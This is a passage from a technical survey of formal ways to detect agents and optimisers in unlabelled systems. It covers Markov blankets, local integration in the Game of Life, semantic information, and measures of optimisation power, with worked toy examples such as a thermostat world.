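Beck and Ramstead acknowledge that most of this literature assumes a blanket and studies what follows from it. They write that a blanket indicates only a possible way to divide a system in two. In a medium where each point interacts with its neighbours, every point has a blanket at every moment. Earlier work therefore also required that the same elements make up the blanket and the object throughout. Beck and Ramstead consider this too strict, because it excludes a flame travelling along a fuse, where the burning material keeps changing, and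 also too loose, because it admits any stretch of the fuse, whatever the flame is doing.

### Finding blankets by clustering

One procedure for finding agents in unlabelled recordings has five steps:

1. Discard variables that hardly change.
2. Group the rest into N clusters, putting variables with high mutual information together.
3. Test each cluster for a blanket. Given the cluster's present state, its next internal state and the next external state should share no more than ε bits.
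4. If the test fails, reduce N and return to step 2.
5. Classify the variables of each remaining cluster as sensory, active or internal, and everything else as external.

The tolerance ε is necessary because real boundaries leak and finite data are noisy, but the choice of ε can change the result. For example, in recordings of the thermostat world one step after the uniform start, dividing the variables into three clusters leaves each one alone. We count H as internal because it has no separate blanket. Given H, the next heater setting and the next temperature still share 0.8 bits. Under a strict tolerance, the procedure rejects the three clusters and tries two. T and H share 1.52 bits, while C shares none with either, so the result is {T, H} and {C}, which merges the controller and the room again. With a tolerance of 1 bit, the procedure would have accepted the three clusters and kept the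 controller and the room separate.

Recordings of the settled room give a worse result. T and H no longer change, so the first step discards them and leaves the bystander bit as the only candidate.

The procedure shows similar weaknesses on simulated controllers that share an environment. It merges agents that interact or use the same resource, because their next states remain dependent and a small ε keeps reducing the number of clusters. It also counts agents that behave identically as one, so a field of solar panels that all respond the same way to the sun forms a single cluster, which passes the blanket test. It misclassifies variables that rarely change, and avoiding this in the simulation required redesigning the controllers so that their variables changed more often. An unrecorded common cause can also make two separate agents look like one.

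The test in step 3 can also pass systems it should fail. For the two copying bits, the next external value is the present internal one. Given that present value, the two next values share no information, so the test misses the direct connection between the bits. Clustering that compared only simultaneous values would also fail to group these bits, because those values are independent.

### Dynamic Markov blanket detection

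Searching for blankets directly takes a lot of computation. The problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case efficiently, and the number of candidates grows combinatorially with the number of components. Beck and Ramstead avoid the search by fitting a model that has a blanket built into it.

The model has three small sets of hidden variables, one each for the environment, the boundary and the object. Their next values are a linear function of their present ones plus noise, and the coefficients that would let the environment and the object affect each other directly are zero. Each measured element, such as a ball or a point on a fuse, has a label at every moment that assigns it to the environment, the boundary or the object. Its measurement depends only on the hidden variables for its current label. Labels may change over time, but an element can't go from environment to object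 without first being part of the boundary.

In each round of fitting, the algorithm infers the hidden variables given provisional labels, uses those variables to revise the labels, and then updates the parameters. Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds from at least ten starts for each system and kept the run with the highest lower bound on the probability of the data. This bound favours models with few effective dimensions, and the choice among the many possible blankets depends on that preference for simplicity.

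The first test was Newton's cradle, a row of five hanging balls that pass momentum along when they collide. An earlier method with fixed blankets, based on the forces between the balls, found one object centred on the middle ball regardless of how the balls moved. The dynamic method most often labelled the swinging balls as the object and the resting ones as the environment. The boundary was then whichever balls were colliding, so it was usually empty. In the second most common solution, the resting balls were the boundary, and a swinging ball was the object on one side and the environment on the other. Beck and Ramstead note that people also see the cradle in both ways.

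For the burning fuse, the data were fuel, oxidiser and temperature at 200 points along the fuse, in 200 simulated runs. The best-scoring solutions labelled the burning zone as the object and its front and back edges as the boundary. Other, lower-scoring solutions labelled the burnt stretch behind the flame as the object. Unexpectedly, the object's hidden variable tracked the release of heat, while the environment's hidden variable tracked the position of the flame.

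In the other two tests, the algorithm's labels are harder to interpret as parts of a system. The Lorenz attractor is a chaotic system in which a single point circles one of two lobes and occasionally switches between them. The algorithm labelled the point as object near the left lobe, environment near the right one, and boundary in between. In Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract and repel each other, a disordered soup formed a cell-like cluster. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and found five. One was the initial soup, two were the membrane before and after it grew rotating arms, and two were the nucleus before and after it tightened. The labels therefore mix parts of a system with phases in its history.

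Beck and Ramstead judged the results by whether they looked sensible to people. The modeller still had to set the number of possible objects and the size of the hidden variables. They also warn that this version is unreliable for prediction, because it treats nonlinear effects as noise and its labels soon become uninformative without new data. None of the four systems contains anything people would ordinarily call an agent, so the tests don't show how the method would handle one.

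### Too rare or too common

Aguilera and colleagues studied how general the static form is in the simplest suitable systems, which are linear, noisy and weakly coupled, with connections that satisfy the one-step form. To first order in the strength of the couplings, the static form holds. To second order, with one variable in each group, the external–internal entry of the inverse covariance matrix is proportional to

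C(e,s) C(i,s) + C(e,a) C(i,a),

where C(x,y) is the strength with which y pushes x. Each product is nonzero when one blanket variable drives both the inside and the outside, as the heater drives both the room and the log. The sum vanishes if the numbers happen to cancel or if the wiring is special. One such wiring is a one-way loop from the outside to the sensors, the inside, the actuators and back to the outside. Another is a boundary two layers thick. With stronger couplings, even these arrangements generally fail unless the couplings are symmetrical.

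This argument applies to exact blankets, and approximate ones do better. If every permitted coupling is 0.1, the inside and outside share only about 0.00002 bits given the blanket. Two variables that push each other directly with the same strength share about 0.007 bits given the rest, so a tolerance between these values would still distinguish the two cases. This is not guaranteed when coupling is strong, as it is between many controllers and what they control.

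Some versions of the free energy principle also rule out certain circulating flows across the boundary, which help keep a system away from equilibrium. Aguilera and colleagues show that, in the systems they studied, this condition requires symmetrical couplings between the groups, whereas the couplings between living things and their surroundings are asymmetrical. Biehl and colleagues prove that a version of this condition, combined with the one-step form, means that sensors can't directly influence the inside and actuators can't directly influence the outside. The variables then form a chain of outside, sensors, actuators and inside, so the names "sensory" and "active" no longer fit.

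Biehl and colleagues also examined the argument that a blanket makes internal states appear to perform inference. They found counterexamples to several of its steps, including cases where the supposed belief about the outside is arbitrarily far from the correct one. They leave open whether the argument can be repaired. This part of their critique doesn't cover newer versions, which assign the belief to the most likely internal state given the blanket. But the blanket alone determines that state, so the blanket variables carry at least as much information about the belief as the actual internal state does.

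Defenders have replied to both critiques. In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022) dispute how Aguilera and colleagues treat surprise and free energy, which bears more on the inference claim than on the boundary. On the boundary, Beck and Ramstead reply that the version based on histories doesn't need the static form and guarantees that blankets exist. This resolves the complaint that blankets are rare, but a condition that every system satisfies can't single out a particular part. Beck and Ramstead accept this. They say that letting blankets move adds many more, and they use simplicity to choose among them because the choice requires a principle from outside the free energy principle.

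Another objection comes from *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), by Johan Bruineberg and colleagues, which criticises the use of blankets in the free energy principle to describe the boundaries of physical things. Judea Pearl introduced blankets as a tool for inference, to identify which variables in a model are enough to estimate the others. In Beck and Ramstead's summary, the objection is that identifying a blanket depends on substantial modelling decisions and that many systems will appear to have several.

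The length of the time step is one such decision, as it was for Weinstein's coupled parts. If someone records only every second step, the outside may appear to affect the inside directly, so the blanket disappears from the model although the system itself hasn't changed. Beck and Ramstead's reply is largely pragmatic. They consider a label good if it helps to predict and compress observations, and they don't claim that labelled objects have any special metaphysical status. On that view, a blanket can be useful without being the one true boundary.

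Moving agents raise a separate problem because a Markov blanket is defined around particular variables. If each variable describes a fixed cell of the world, an agent that moves leaves its original variables behind. A blanket large enough to cover everywhere the agent might go would also enclose much that isn't part of it, and defining the blanket to follow the agent requires already knowing where the agent is. One response is to let the labels change over time, so that the model infers the boundary's location along with everything else.

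### Boundaries without goals

A rock can have a Markov blanket too. If its atoms interact only with their neighbours and the time step is short, a thin surface layer separates the atoms inside from the air. Heat and pressure reach the interior through that layer, so variables in the layer can count as sensory. The blanket condition does not require the part to bring about any outcome, and Beck and Ramstead apply the same framework to protons, flames and rigid bodies.

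When the free energy principle describes behaviour as goal-directed, the goals come from the system's attractor, the set of states to which it keeps returning. Friston and colleagues consider a system that cycles through a series of unstable fixed points, states where it would stay if nothing disturbed it. Such a system looks as if it were seeking each point in turn, or collecting rewards if we call the points rewards. But the marble in syrup also returns to its hollow after every push, and its surface separates its interior from the syrup. We can't tell from this boundary and resting state whether the marble would have behaved differently if the hollow had been somewhere else.

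## Finding parts that move, change their material and maintain themselves

The Game of Life is a cellular automaton in which every cell is live or dead. A live cell stays live if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell becomes live if exactly three are. Five live cells in the right arrangement form a glider, which cycles through four shapes and moves one cell diagonally each cycle. After twelve steps it has left every cell it started on. People watching it see a single moving thing, but no fixed set of cells corresponds to it.

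Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, describe three obstacles of this kind, using an imaginary model of the whole biosphere:

- Metabolism. If the model tracks particles, we can list the particles of a bacterium and follow them. Some time later many of them are floating in the water, and the bacterium consists of others.
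- Motility. If the model instead records the state of every point in space, the bacterium swims out of any region we mark, which is the problem that moving agents pose for Markov blankets.
- Counterfactual variation. From a slightly different starting state, the bacterium would have been somewhere else at that moment, or would never have existed.

The method of Krakauer and colleagues allows for metabolism and motility by letting the set of variables that make up a part change from moment to moment. But their measures average over all possible histories, so at any given moment the part consists of the same variables in every history. That works only if the organism's location at each moment is also the same in every history.

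In his thesis, Biehl bases these requirements on the principle that a definition of entities must not rule out anything that some agents do. He grants that renaming the variables could sometimes make the movement disappear, so that an organism would stay on "its own" variables. But no renaming works in general, because a glider and a motionless block can occupy the same cell in different histories, and the same renaming can't keep both on fixed variables.

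### Patterns instead of variables

Biehl and colleagues replace sets of variables with spatiotemporal patterns. A spatiotemporal pattern fixes the values of chosen variables at chosen times, for example "this cell is live at step 1 and its neighbour is dead at step 2". A complete history of the world is a pattern that fixes every variable at every time. A smaller pattern occurs in a history if the history contains all the values the pattern fixes. The whole life of a glider is one pattern, which occurs in only some histories.

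This also avoids a problem with methods that look for structures one moment at a time, which must then decide which structure at one step continues which structure from the step before. The match is usually obvious, but Biehl points out that it isn't when two gliders collide and a glider comes out.

Most patterns are arbitrary collections of values, so we need a test for the ones that hang together. Biehl's idea is that every part of an entity should make every other part more probable. Suppose we cut a pattern x into k blocks x₁, …, xₖ. The specific local integration of x for this cut is

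log₂ [ p(x) / ( p(x₁) p(x₂) … p(xₖ) ) ].

Cutting a pattern x into blocks gives a positive value if the blocks occur together more often than they would by chance. The complete local integration of x is the lowest value that any cut gives, and x counts as an entity if that value is above zero. This is a property of one particular pattern, whereas mutual information averages over all values of the variables.

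The intuition comes from living things. Half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one, so finding one half makes the other half likely. Half a rock is still a rock, so Biehl and colleagues expect rocks to be less integrated in space, though strongly integrated in time. Biehl notes that soap bubbles also pass the test, so it picks out entities in general, and further criteria are needed to determine which of them are agents.

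### What the measure picks out

The first example system in Biehl's thesis consists of two independent bits that never change. Suppose all starting values are equally likely and we follow the bits for three moments. The pattern "the first bit is 0 at all three moments" has probability 1/2, and so does each of its parts. Cutting it into two blocks gives log₂ [(1/2) / (1/4)] = 1 bit, and cutting it into three gives 2 bits. The minimum over all cuts is 1 bit, so the pattern is an entity. If we add the history of the second bit, the combined pattern has probability 1/4. Cutting it between the two bits gives log₂ [(1/4) / (1/4)] = 0, so the combined pattern is not an entity.

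The measure therefore correctly separates the two bits, but it also accepts fragments. The first bit at any two of the three moments, even the first and last without the middle, scores the same 1 bit as its full history, so complete local integration alone doesn't determine when an entity begins and ends.

A theorem in the thesis relates these entities to the ways of dividing a complete history into blocks. We rank all the divisions by their specific local integration, lowest first, and discard each one that has a finer version scoring as low or lower. In the divisions that remain, every block is either a single value or an entity, and every entity in the history appears as a block in at least one of them. For the two constant bits, the lowest-scoring division that remains separates one bit from the other.

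In the second example system, two binary variables interact slightly, and the test is sensitive to even a weak interaction. Suppose that at each step the first variable flips alone with probability 0.01, the second flips alone with probability 0.01, and both flip together with probability 0.01. Both then keep their values 97% of the time, compared with 96.04% if they flipped independently at the same individual rates. Over two moments, the pattern in which neither variable changes has a complete local integration of 0.014 bits. Because this is above zero, the pair now counts as an entity, as does each variable on its own, which scores 0.97 bits.

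The measure has a more serious problem in the thermostat world. Once the room has settled, the temperature and the heater setting are both certain. Nothing can make a certain value more probable, so separating that value from the rest of a pattern always gives zero, and no entity can include the heater or the room from then on. The bystander bit still forms an entity that lasts as long as the observation does. Like stochastic interaction, this measure fails to detect a part once control succeeds.

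Biehl and colleagues ran their own tests on a Game of Life with only 4 × 4 cells and wrapped edges, starting from all states with equal probability and looking at steps 8 to 10. They computed only the cut into single cells, which is a necessary but not sufficient condition for integration. The empty grid scored 4.9, and the highest-scoring history of the whole grid scored 85.4. In one history with a moving shape, they searched for the highest- and lowest-scoring patterns that fix 14 of the 16 cells at each step. These scored 54.4 and 32.5, and the cells in each changed from step to step. When they moved the starting state down by one cell, the highest-scoring pattern's original cells scored only 39.8, but the same cells moved down by one scored 54.4 again.

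These results show that the measure can follow a moving pattern, but not that it finds the right one. The moved pattern had to keep the same score, because the rule is identical at every cell and all starting states were equally likely. The maximum score for a pattern x with k blocks is −(k − 1) log₂ p(x), so very common patterns, such as the empty grid, have a lower maximum than rarer ones with the same number of blocks. Biehl and colleagues had hoped to recover familiar shapes such as the blinker, a row of three live cells that keeps turning by 90 degrees. They call the results inconclusive for structures that matter to agents.

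### Acting and perceiving without a fixed body

An agent's perceptions and actions are easy to define when the agent and environment are fixed sets of variables. In *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, Biehl and Polani (2017) group environment states together if they have the same effect on the agent's next state, whatever its present state. Each group is one perception. They define actions in the same way, by grouping the agent's states according to their effect on the environment. If the heater is the agent, the thermostat world has five perceptions, one for each temperature, because any two temperatures affect the next setting differently for at least one present setting. The bystander bit doesn't affect the next setting, so it adds no perceptions. There are three actions, one for each heater setting.

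For patterns this is harder, because a pattern already contains everything the entity ever did. It has no options left. Biehl and Polani therefore compare it with other entities that could have occurred. An entity acts at time t if, in some other possible history, there is an entity that

- occupies the same variables at time t,
- has exactly the same surroundings at time t, and
- differs from the first entity one step later.

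The surroundings are identical in both cases, so no observer within them could predict which continuation will follow. Biehl and Polani thus capture the idea that an action comes from the agent rather than just happening to it, without having to define an observer. A sunrise is not an action in this sense, because others can predict it. The two entities may differ in the values of the same variables, or in which variables they occupy, as when an animal goes left in one history and right in another.

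They define perception for patterns to include every influence the surroundings have on how an entity continues. For a fixed agent, this matches the ordinary notion of perception, and the agent has an action exactly when the environment does not determine it.

Neither notion requires a purpose. Random events would count as actions, and Biehl and Polani rely on the choice of entities and a future definition of goals to exclude them. The definition of action gives odd results in simple cases. A bit that never changes acts at every step, because it could have had the other value in the same surroundings and would then have kept that value. The heater, if we take its histories as the entities, can act only at the first step. After that, the room's temperature determines its setting, so it could not have had a different setting in the same surroundings. Like the measures of autonomy, this definition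 favours things that stay the same over things that control their surroundings.

### Starting from a known glider

Randall Beer applied the idea of autopoiesis to the glider in two 2014 papers, *Characterizing Autopoiesis in the Game of Life* and *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life*. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the term for a network of processes that keeps producing the components it consists of. Beer took the glider as given and asked which cells help produce its next shape. This gave him a boundary that includes a layer of dead cells around the live ones. He then examined which surroundings destroy the glider and how it responds to the rest. He calls the encounters it survives its cognitive domain.

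Biehl considers Beer's account one of the most complete attempts to define an agent formally, and Biehl and Polani describe their own definition of perception as essentially a formal version of the cognitive domain. They differ from Beer on action, because they require that the glider could have continued differently, while his implicit notion requires only that it continues.

Beer's method depends on someone first recognising the glider by eye. Biehl notes that it doesn't define in general which structures are entities, and that hard cases call for further decisions, for instance when a structure briefly stops reproducing itself and then recovers. Biehl's own measure does give a general definition, but automatic searches have so far succeeded only in his two-variable systems and 4 × 4 grid, where there was little to find. These results don't show that the measure would pick out a glider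 among unlabelled cells.

### Information that keeps a system in existence

Beer defines the glider's boundary by self-maintenance, meaning that the glider at one step produces the glider at the next. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, quantify self-maintenance by asking how much of the information a system has about its environment contributes to the system's continued existence. They call that portion semantic information.

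We begin with a division into a system X and an environment Y, a probability distribution over their starting states, and a length of time τ. The viability of the system is the negative of its entropy at time τ:

V = −S(X at time τ).

Kolchinsky and Wolpert use entropy because very few arrangements of a system's matter are alive. They cite an estimate that the possible arrangements of the atoms in an *E. coli* bacterium outnumber the living ones by a factor of about 2 to the power of 46 million. A system with high entropy spreads its probability over so many states that little of it can fall on the few viable ones. So low entropy is necessary for survival, but it doesn't guarantee it, since a system that is almost certain to be dead can also have low entropy. They mention the probability of being in a viable state as an alternative measure, but using it requires knowing which states are viable.

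To test whether a system's information about its environment matters, the original system is compared with a scrambled version. The scrambled version replaces the joint starting distribution p(x, y) with p(x)p(y), which leaves the system and the environment individually unchanged but removes every correlation between them. Both versions then run under the same rules, and the value of the information is the system's viability in the original version minus its viability in the scrambled one.

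Some birds hide food in a forest and remember where it is. If we move each of these birds to a random forest, its memories no longer fit and it is more likely to die within the year, so its information about its forest has a high value. Rocks moved from field to field last as long as before, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value.

Full scrambling shows whether information matters but not which part of it matters. Kolchinsky and Wolpert therefore also scramble partially, by grouping some states of the environment so that the system keeps information only about which group the environment is in. Among the groupings that leave viability unchanged, they choose the one that preserves the least mutual information, and they define the amount preserved as the amount of semantic information.

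### A food seeker in five places

In the worked example, an agent starts at place 3, the middle of a row of five places, and food is equally likely to be in any of the five. The agent has a stored target, which at the start is the food's location. It moves towards its target and eats when it comes within one place of the food. Its satiation has a maximum of five and drops by one with each step without food. At zero, the agent dies. The dead state has an internal entropy of 100 bits, because there are many more ways of being dead than alive.

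The agent begins with log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food. If the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat at once, so it doesn't matter which of the three it is. Merging them leaves three possibilities with probabilities 1/5, 3/5 and 1/5, which have an entropy of 1.37 bits. This is the semantic information, about 60% of the total.

Over five steps, Kolchinsky and Wolpert find that the information is worth 22.1 bits of viability, or about 9.5 bits for each bit of information. A simple calculation gives roughly the same value. With a random target, the agent misses the food only if the food is at one end and the target is in the middle or further away. That happens in 6 of 25 cases, and multiplying this fraction by the 100 bits of entropy that the modeller assigned to death gives 24 bits. The value therefore depends almost entirely on that assigned entropy, while the 1.37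 bits don't depend on it in this way.

In a second version, the agent moves away from its target. It still has 1.37 bits of semantic information, but the value is now −13.7 bits because the agent would do better with no information. The amount shows that the information affects survival, and the sign of the value shows whether it helps.

A bacterium that swims towards sugar keeps acquiring information, whereas the birds and the food seeker have theirs from the start. For such cases, Kolchinsky and Wolpert keep the starting state unchanged and scramble the flow of information from the environment into the system at every step. They do this by making the system's next state depend only on its own present state. They measure the flow by how much the environment adds to a prediction of the system's next state. This quantity is called nC in the work on individuality.

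### Searching for divisions with high semantic information

Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest that a physical system is an autonomous agent to the extent that it has a large amount of semantic information. If so, one could find agents by trying many divisions into system and environment, lengths of time and starting distributions, and keeping those with the most semantic information. They did not run this search, and they leave open which of their measures it should maximise.

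The thermostat world is small enough to try it. One step after the uniform start, the heater and room share 1.52 bits of information. If we scramble that information, the thermostat is still unsettled two steps later in two cases out of five, while the original has settled in every case. The information has a value of 1.37 bits, whether we calculate it for the heater or the room, and adding the bystander bit to either doesn't change it. A controller that keeps reading the temperature needs little stored information, and after one more step all of these values are zero because the thermostat recovers from any starting state.

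Scrambling the flow of information gives a better result. After three steps from a uniform start, a heater that can't respond to the temperature has about 1.5 bits of entropy instead of none, so the flow's value to the heater is about 1.5 bits. Its value to the room is zero, because the heater responds to whatever temperature the scrambling produces and the room still settles. The search would therefore return {H}, the controller alone, and {H, C}, the controller with the bystander.

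This is the first measure that separates the controller from the room without someone first identifying the controller, but the result depends on how we write the heater's rule. The rule refers to the new temperature. We could rewrite it as an equivalent function of the old temperature and old setting, and the undisturbed system would behave identically. But under scrambling, the heater would respond to a temperature that never occurred, and the flow would have value for the room too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that in such cases the modeller has to specify how the environment responds. The marble in syrup also gets the same scores as the thermostat if we write its equations in the same form, with its velocity as the controller.

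Values add up for independent systems, so a pair of unrelated birds scores higher than either bird, and a search that maximises the value would favour flocks. Dividing by the amount of information removes this advantage but doesn't stop the search from merging the birds. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also hold the division between system and environment fixed from the start until time τ and leave growing systems for later work. Their food seeker can move only because its location is one of its own variables. If it were a shape on a grid of cells, we would first have to solve the glider problem.

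### A flame, a rock and a missile

A rock persists because its material changes slowly. Scrambling does it no harm, so it has hardly any semantic information. The criterion therefore handles rocks better than Markov blankets and local integration, which both admit them.

A candle flame is a harder case because it maintains itself in a fairly literal sense. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, and it continually replaces its material. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss a similar case, a hurricane, which draws its energy from a warm ocean. If we swap hurricanes between equally warm oceans, they are about as likely to survive the next hour as before, so their information about the ocean has little value. By the same reasoning, flames swapped between similar candles would burn on as before, so their information about the candle also has little value.

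But this assumes that scrambling always puts a flame on a candle. Suppose half of all tables have a burning candle and the other half are bare. Flame and candle then share 1 bit of information. Scrambling puts half of the flames on bare tables, where they go out, so a quarter of the tables have a flame instead of half. If viability is the probability of a flame, that bit is vital, and the flame resembles the food seeker. If viability is negative entropy and we record only whether a table has a flame, scrambling raises viability from −1 to −0.81 bits, so the same bit appears harmful. Whether the flame counts as an agent therefore depends on the modeller's choice of starting distribution and viability function.

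Agents with goals other than survival are the hardest case. Kolchinsky and Wolpert reply that an agent almost always has to stay in existence to achieve anything else over time, so viability should capture a minimal part of nearly every goal. This is plausible for organisms most of the time, but a guided missile is an exception. If we scramble its information about the target, it misses and stays intact for longer, so the information has a negative value, like that of the agent that runs away from food. The amount of semantic information is still positive, so a search for large amounts could find the missile, but we couldn't tell from the result what it was aiming at.

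Even that search would miss a chess program. If viability is the probability that the program keeps running, and it runs whether it wins or loses, then its information about the board contributes nothing to its viability. Using the probability of winning instead would give a sensible answer, but we would then be supplying the goal that the criterion was meant to find.

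## Testing for optimisation and finding the part responsible

Survival is only one outcome a system might bring about. If we don't want to choose the outcome in advance, we can run the system from many starting states and check whether they lead to the same place. Alex Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, builds a definition on this idea. An optimising system has

- a basin of attraction, which is the set of starting states from which the tendency holds
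- a target set, smaller than the basin, towards which the system moves from anywhere in the basin
- the ability to absorb disturbances, meaning that it still moves towards the same target set after someone interferes with it on the way.

The thermostat world qualifies. Its basin contains all 30 states, and its target set contains the two states with T = 2 and H = 0. If someone changes T, H or C, the world returns to the target set within three steps. The bystander bit alone doesn't qualify, because it keeps alternating between its two states.

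One of Flint's examples is a program that computes the square root of two. It stores an estimate x and repeatedly moves it a short way down the slope of (x² − 2)², which is lowest where x² = 2. If someone overwrites x while the program is running, later steps can correct the error and reach the same answer, whereas overwriting a variable in most programs would ruin the result. Flint takes the basin to be every number that x can hold. With the step size in his code, the basin is smaller, because an estimate of −1 moves to minus the square root of two and an estimate of 100 overshoots further at every step. The program is still an optimising system, but anyone testing it has to work out which values of x are in the basin.

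Another example is a tree in a sealed plot of fertile ground. The target set is the tiny fraction of possible arrangements of the plot's atoms that include a full-grown tree. If we move soil, strip leaves or even cut the trunk at its base, the tree grows back towards one of those arrangements.

Flint gives colliding billiard balls as an example of a system that fails the test for optimisation, because moving one ball changes where they all come to rest. But the states in which every ball is at rest also form a small set, and the balls reach it whatever we do. Flint's conclusion holds only if the target set specifies the balls' positions, so the result depends on which target sets we allow.

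Flint deliberately doesn't say which part of a system does the optimising, and compares the question to asking whether a planet or its star does the orbiting. He allows that some systems, such as a robot moving a vase, divide fairly cleanly into an engine and an object, and he calls the extent of this division duality. A tree doesn't divide this way, even into its DNA and everything else, because every cell has a copy of the DNA and the copies do nothing without the rest of the cell and the tree.

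### Attractors, small sets and systems that never settle

In a review published with *The ground of optimization*, the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy objects that the condition about disturbances is redundant. If a disturbance leaves the system inside its basin, the system will still move to the target set, because that is what being in the basin means. Without the condition, the definition is the standard one of an attractor in dynamical systems theory. Flint acknowledges the close connection, and Kosoy's point is correct, but it concerns the definition's novelty more than its usefulness. The definition therefore covers very simple systems, including a ball in a valley and the marble in syrup. The wiki entry *Defining optimization* treats attractors as dull optimisers and agents as the more interesting kind.

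The requirement that the target set be smaller than the basin is hard to apply in infinite state spaces. *Motivations for the Definition of an Optimisation Space* gives the example of a square-root algorithm that converges to a small neighbourhood of the answer. That neighbourhood contains as many numbers as the whole positive line. We can compare lengths instead of counting points, but then we have to choose the scale on which to measure them.

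*Defining optimization* concludes that optimisation can only be temporary in ergodic systems, where a trajectory eventually spreads over the whole state space. Flint discusses a physical version of this problem, in which the contents of any sealed chamber eventually become a uniform gas. He suggests either assuming an outside source of power or requiring the tendency towards the target to hold only up to some time. The gas isn't a target in his sense because almost all possible arrangements of the atoms are gas-like, which would make the target set almost as large as the basin.

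An ergodic system can still have a clear target. Suppose that at each step there is a 1% chance that T and H are reset to random values. The thermostat world then visits all its states again and again, but it spends about 98% of its time at T = 2 and H = 0. We can identify the target by where the system spends most of its time and how quickly it returns there.

### Optimisation in bits

Flint's definition gives a yes or no for a chosen target set. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, instead measures how improbable the outcome is. We need a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes, and a way of measuring sets of outcomes, such as counting them. The amount of optimisation in an outcome x is then

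log₂ (number of all outcomes / number of outcomes at least as good as x).

The second-best of eight outcomes, for example, scores log₂ (8/2) = 2 bits.

In the thermostat world, suppose that T = 2 with H = 0 ranks first. This is one of 15 combinations of temperature and heater setting, so reaching it scores log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits. Including the bystander bit doubles both the number of top-ranked states and the total number of states, so the score doesn't change. If the ranking concerns only the temperature, reaching T = 2 scores log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. If it ranks temperatures by their distance from 2, partial success also counts, and ending at 1 or 3 scores about 0.7 bits.

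Yudkowsky observes that an optimiser can reduce disorder in the variables it optimises only by adding disorder elsewhere, for instance as waste heat. The thermostat's rule turns 15 combinations into one, which a reversible law cannot do. In a world with reversible laws, disorder in other variables would have to rise by at least the same 3.9 bits if all 15 combinations were equally likely at the start.

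The measure depends on how we rank the states. A room that always ended at T = 4 with the heater at +1 would also score 3.9 bits if we ranked that state first. Yudkowsky responds that some of the evidence must be used to infer the preferences, and that assuming an optimiser is worthwhile only if the improvement in predictions outweighs the added length of the description. For example, we can describe a coin that always lands heads without assuming that it wants to.

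The measure also depends on what we expect without optimisation. If we know the thermostat's full rule, T = 2 is certain after three steps, and its improbability is zero. A commenter on a later article about such measures objects that someone who knew everything would therefore find no optimisers. The reply is that the measure is of how surprising the outcome would be if no optimiser were present. This answers the objection when we know what the optimiser is. In an unlabelled world, we don't know what to leave out, but we could leave out each part in turn and see what changes.

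A high score isn't always evidence for an optimiser. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post points out that if any optimiser that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, an outcome of only 10 bits is evidence against there being one. The evidence depends on how probable the actual outcome is with an optimiser compared to without one.

### What a measure should satisfy

A ranking orders outcomes from worst to best but doesn't show how much better one is than another. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and a rational agent prefers gambles with higher average utility. In *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023) look for a measure of optimisation that uses these numbers. They require that the measure stay the same when we multiply all utilities by a positive number or add a constant to them, because neither change affects the agent's choices.

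A ranking of outcomes may not be enough, as an example with three outcomes shows. Their utilities are 0, 3 and 4, and they are equally likely by default. An action that guarantees the middle outcome has an expected utility of 3 and scores log₂ (3/2), or 0.58 bits, on Yudkowsky's measure. An action that gives the best or the worst outcome with equal probability has an expected utility of 2 but scores an average of 0.79 bits.

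MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel consider replacing the default probability of doing at least this well with a share of the default expected utility, counted from the worst outcome upwards. This meets the requirement about scale, but it depends on the utility of the worst outcome even if that outcome never happens. With three equally likely outcomes worth 0, 4 and 8, achieving the best one scores 0.58 bits. If we add an impossible outcome worth minus a million, the score becomes 1.58. (They write that such an outcome can push the score arbitrarily low, but on their formula it moves towards Yudkowsky's original figure.)

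They also examine a proposal by John Wentworth that assigns each outcome with utility u a probability proportional to 2^u. Maximising expected utility then amounts to minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome in a code built for those probabilities. But one bit in this code equals one unit of utility, so doubling every utility doubles the amount of optimisation.

These failures are not accidental. Let p be the default distribution over finitely many outcomes, q the distribution an action brings about, and u the utility function. We might ask that a measure

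- change continuously with p, q and u
- stay the same when we multiply u by a positive number
- stay the same when we add a constant to u
- be zero when q and p have the same expected utility
- rise whenever the expected utility of q rises
- average correctly, so that a mixture of two distributions scores the same mixture of their scores.

The only measures that meet all six conditions are the expected utility of q with a new zero point and unit. The averaging condition means that the measure is an average of scores for single outcomes. The measure must also rise with expected utility, so these scores must rank all gambles as u does, which means they can differ from u only in their zero point and unit. The default distribution then fixes the zero point. One such measure is the gain in expected utility divided by the difference in utility between the best and worst outcomes. It adds little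 to expected utility itself, and getting something more like a theory of information for optimisation requires giving up one of the conditions.

Scott Garrabrant has suggested giving up averaging and instead measuring the smallest change to the default distribution that would produce an expected utility at least as high as the one achieved. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the default distribution to the changed one. If T = 2 has a utility of 1, every other temperature has a utility of 0, and all five are equally likely by default, then a heater that succeeds 99% of the time scores 4.6 bits. A heater that never fails scores infinitely many bits, because the default allows temperatures that the new distribution rules out. Yudkowsky's 2.3 bits seem more sensible for this world, though they don't reflect how much better one temperature is than another.

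### Changing or freezing one part

To find the part responsible, we can interfere with one part at a time and see whether the system still reaches its target. The wiki entry *Optimizer* compares two states that differ only in one region. If one leads to optimisation and the other doesn't, that is good evidence that the region is responsible for the optimisation.

Alex Altair's *Draft: The optimization toolbox* (2023) describes a similar test for the Game of Life, to which Krakovna and Kumar's *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) also applies Flint's ideas. We take a board that strongly optimises something, change some cells and rerun it. If the optimisation stops, the optimiser is in those cells. Altair's example of a robustness test uses a glider gun, a pattern that keeps producing gliders. He suggests flipping each cell in turn, running the board for 1,000 generations and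 counting the gliders. He expected most flips either to change nothing or to destroy the gun, but had not run the calculation.

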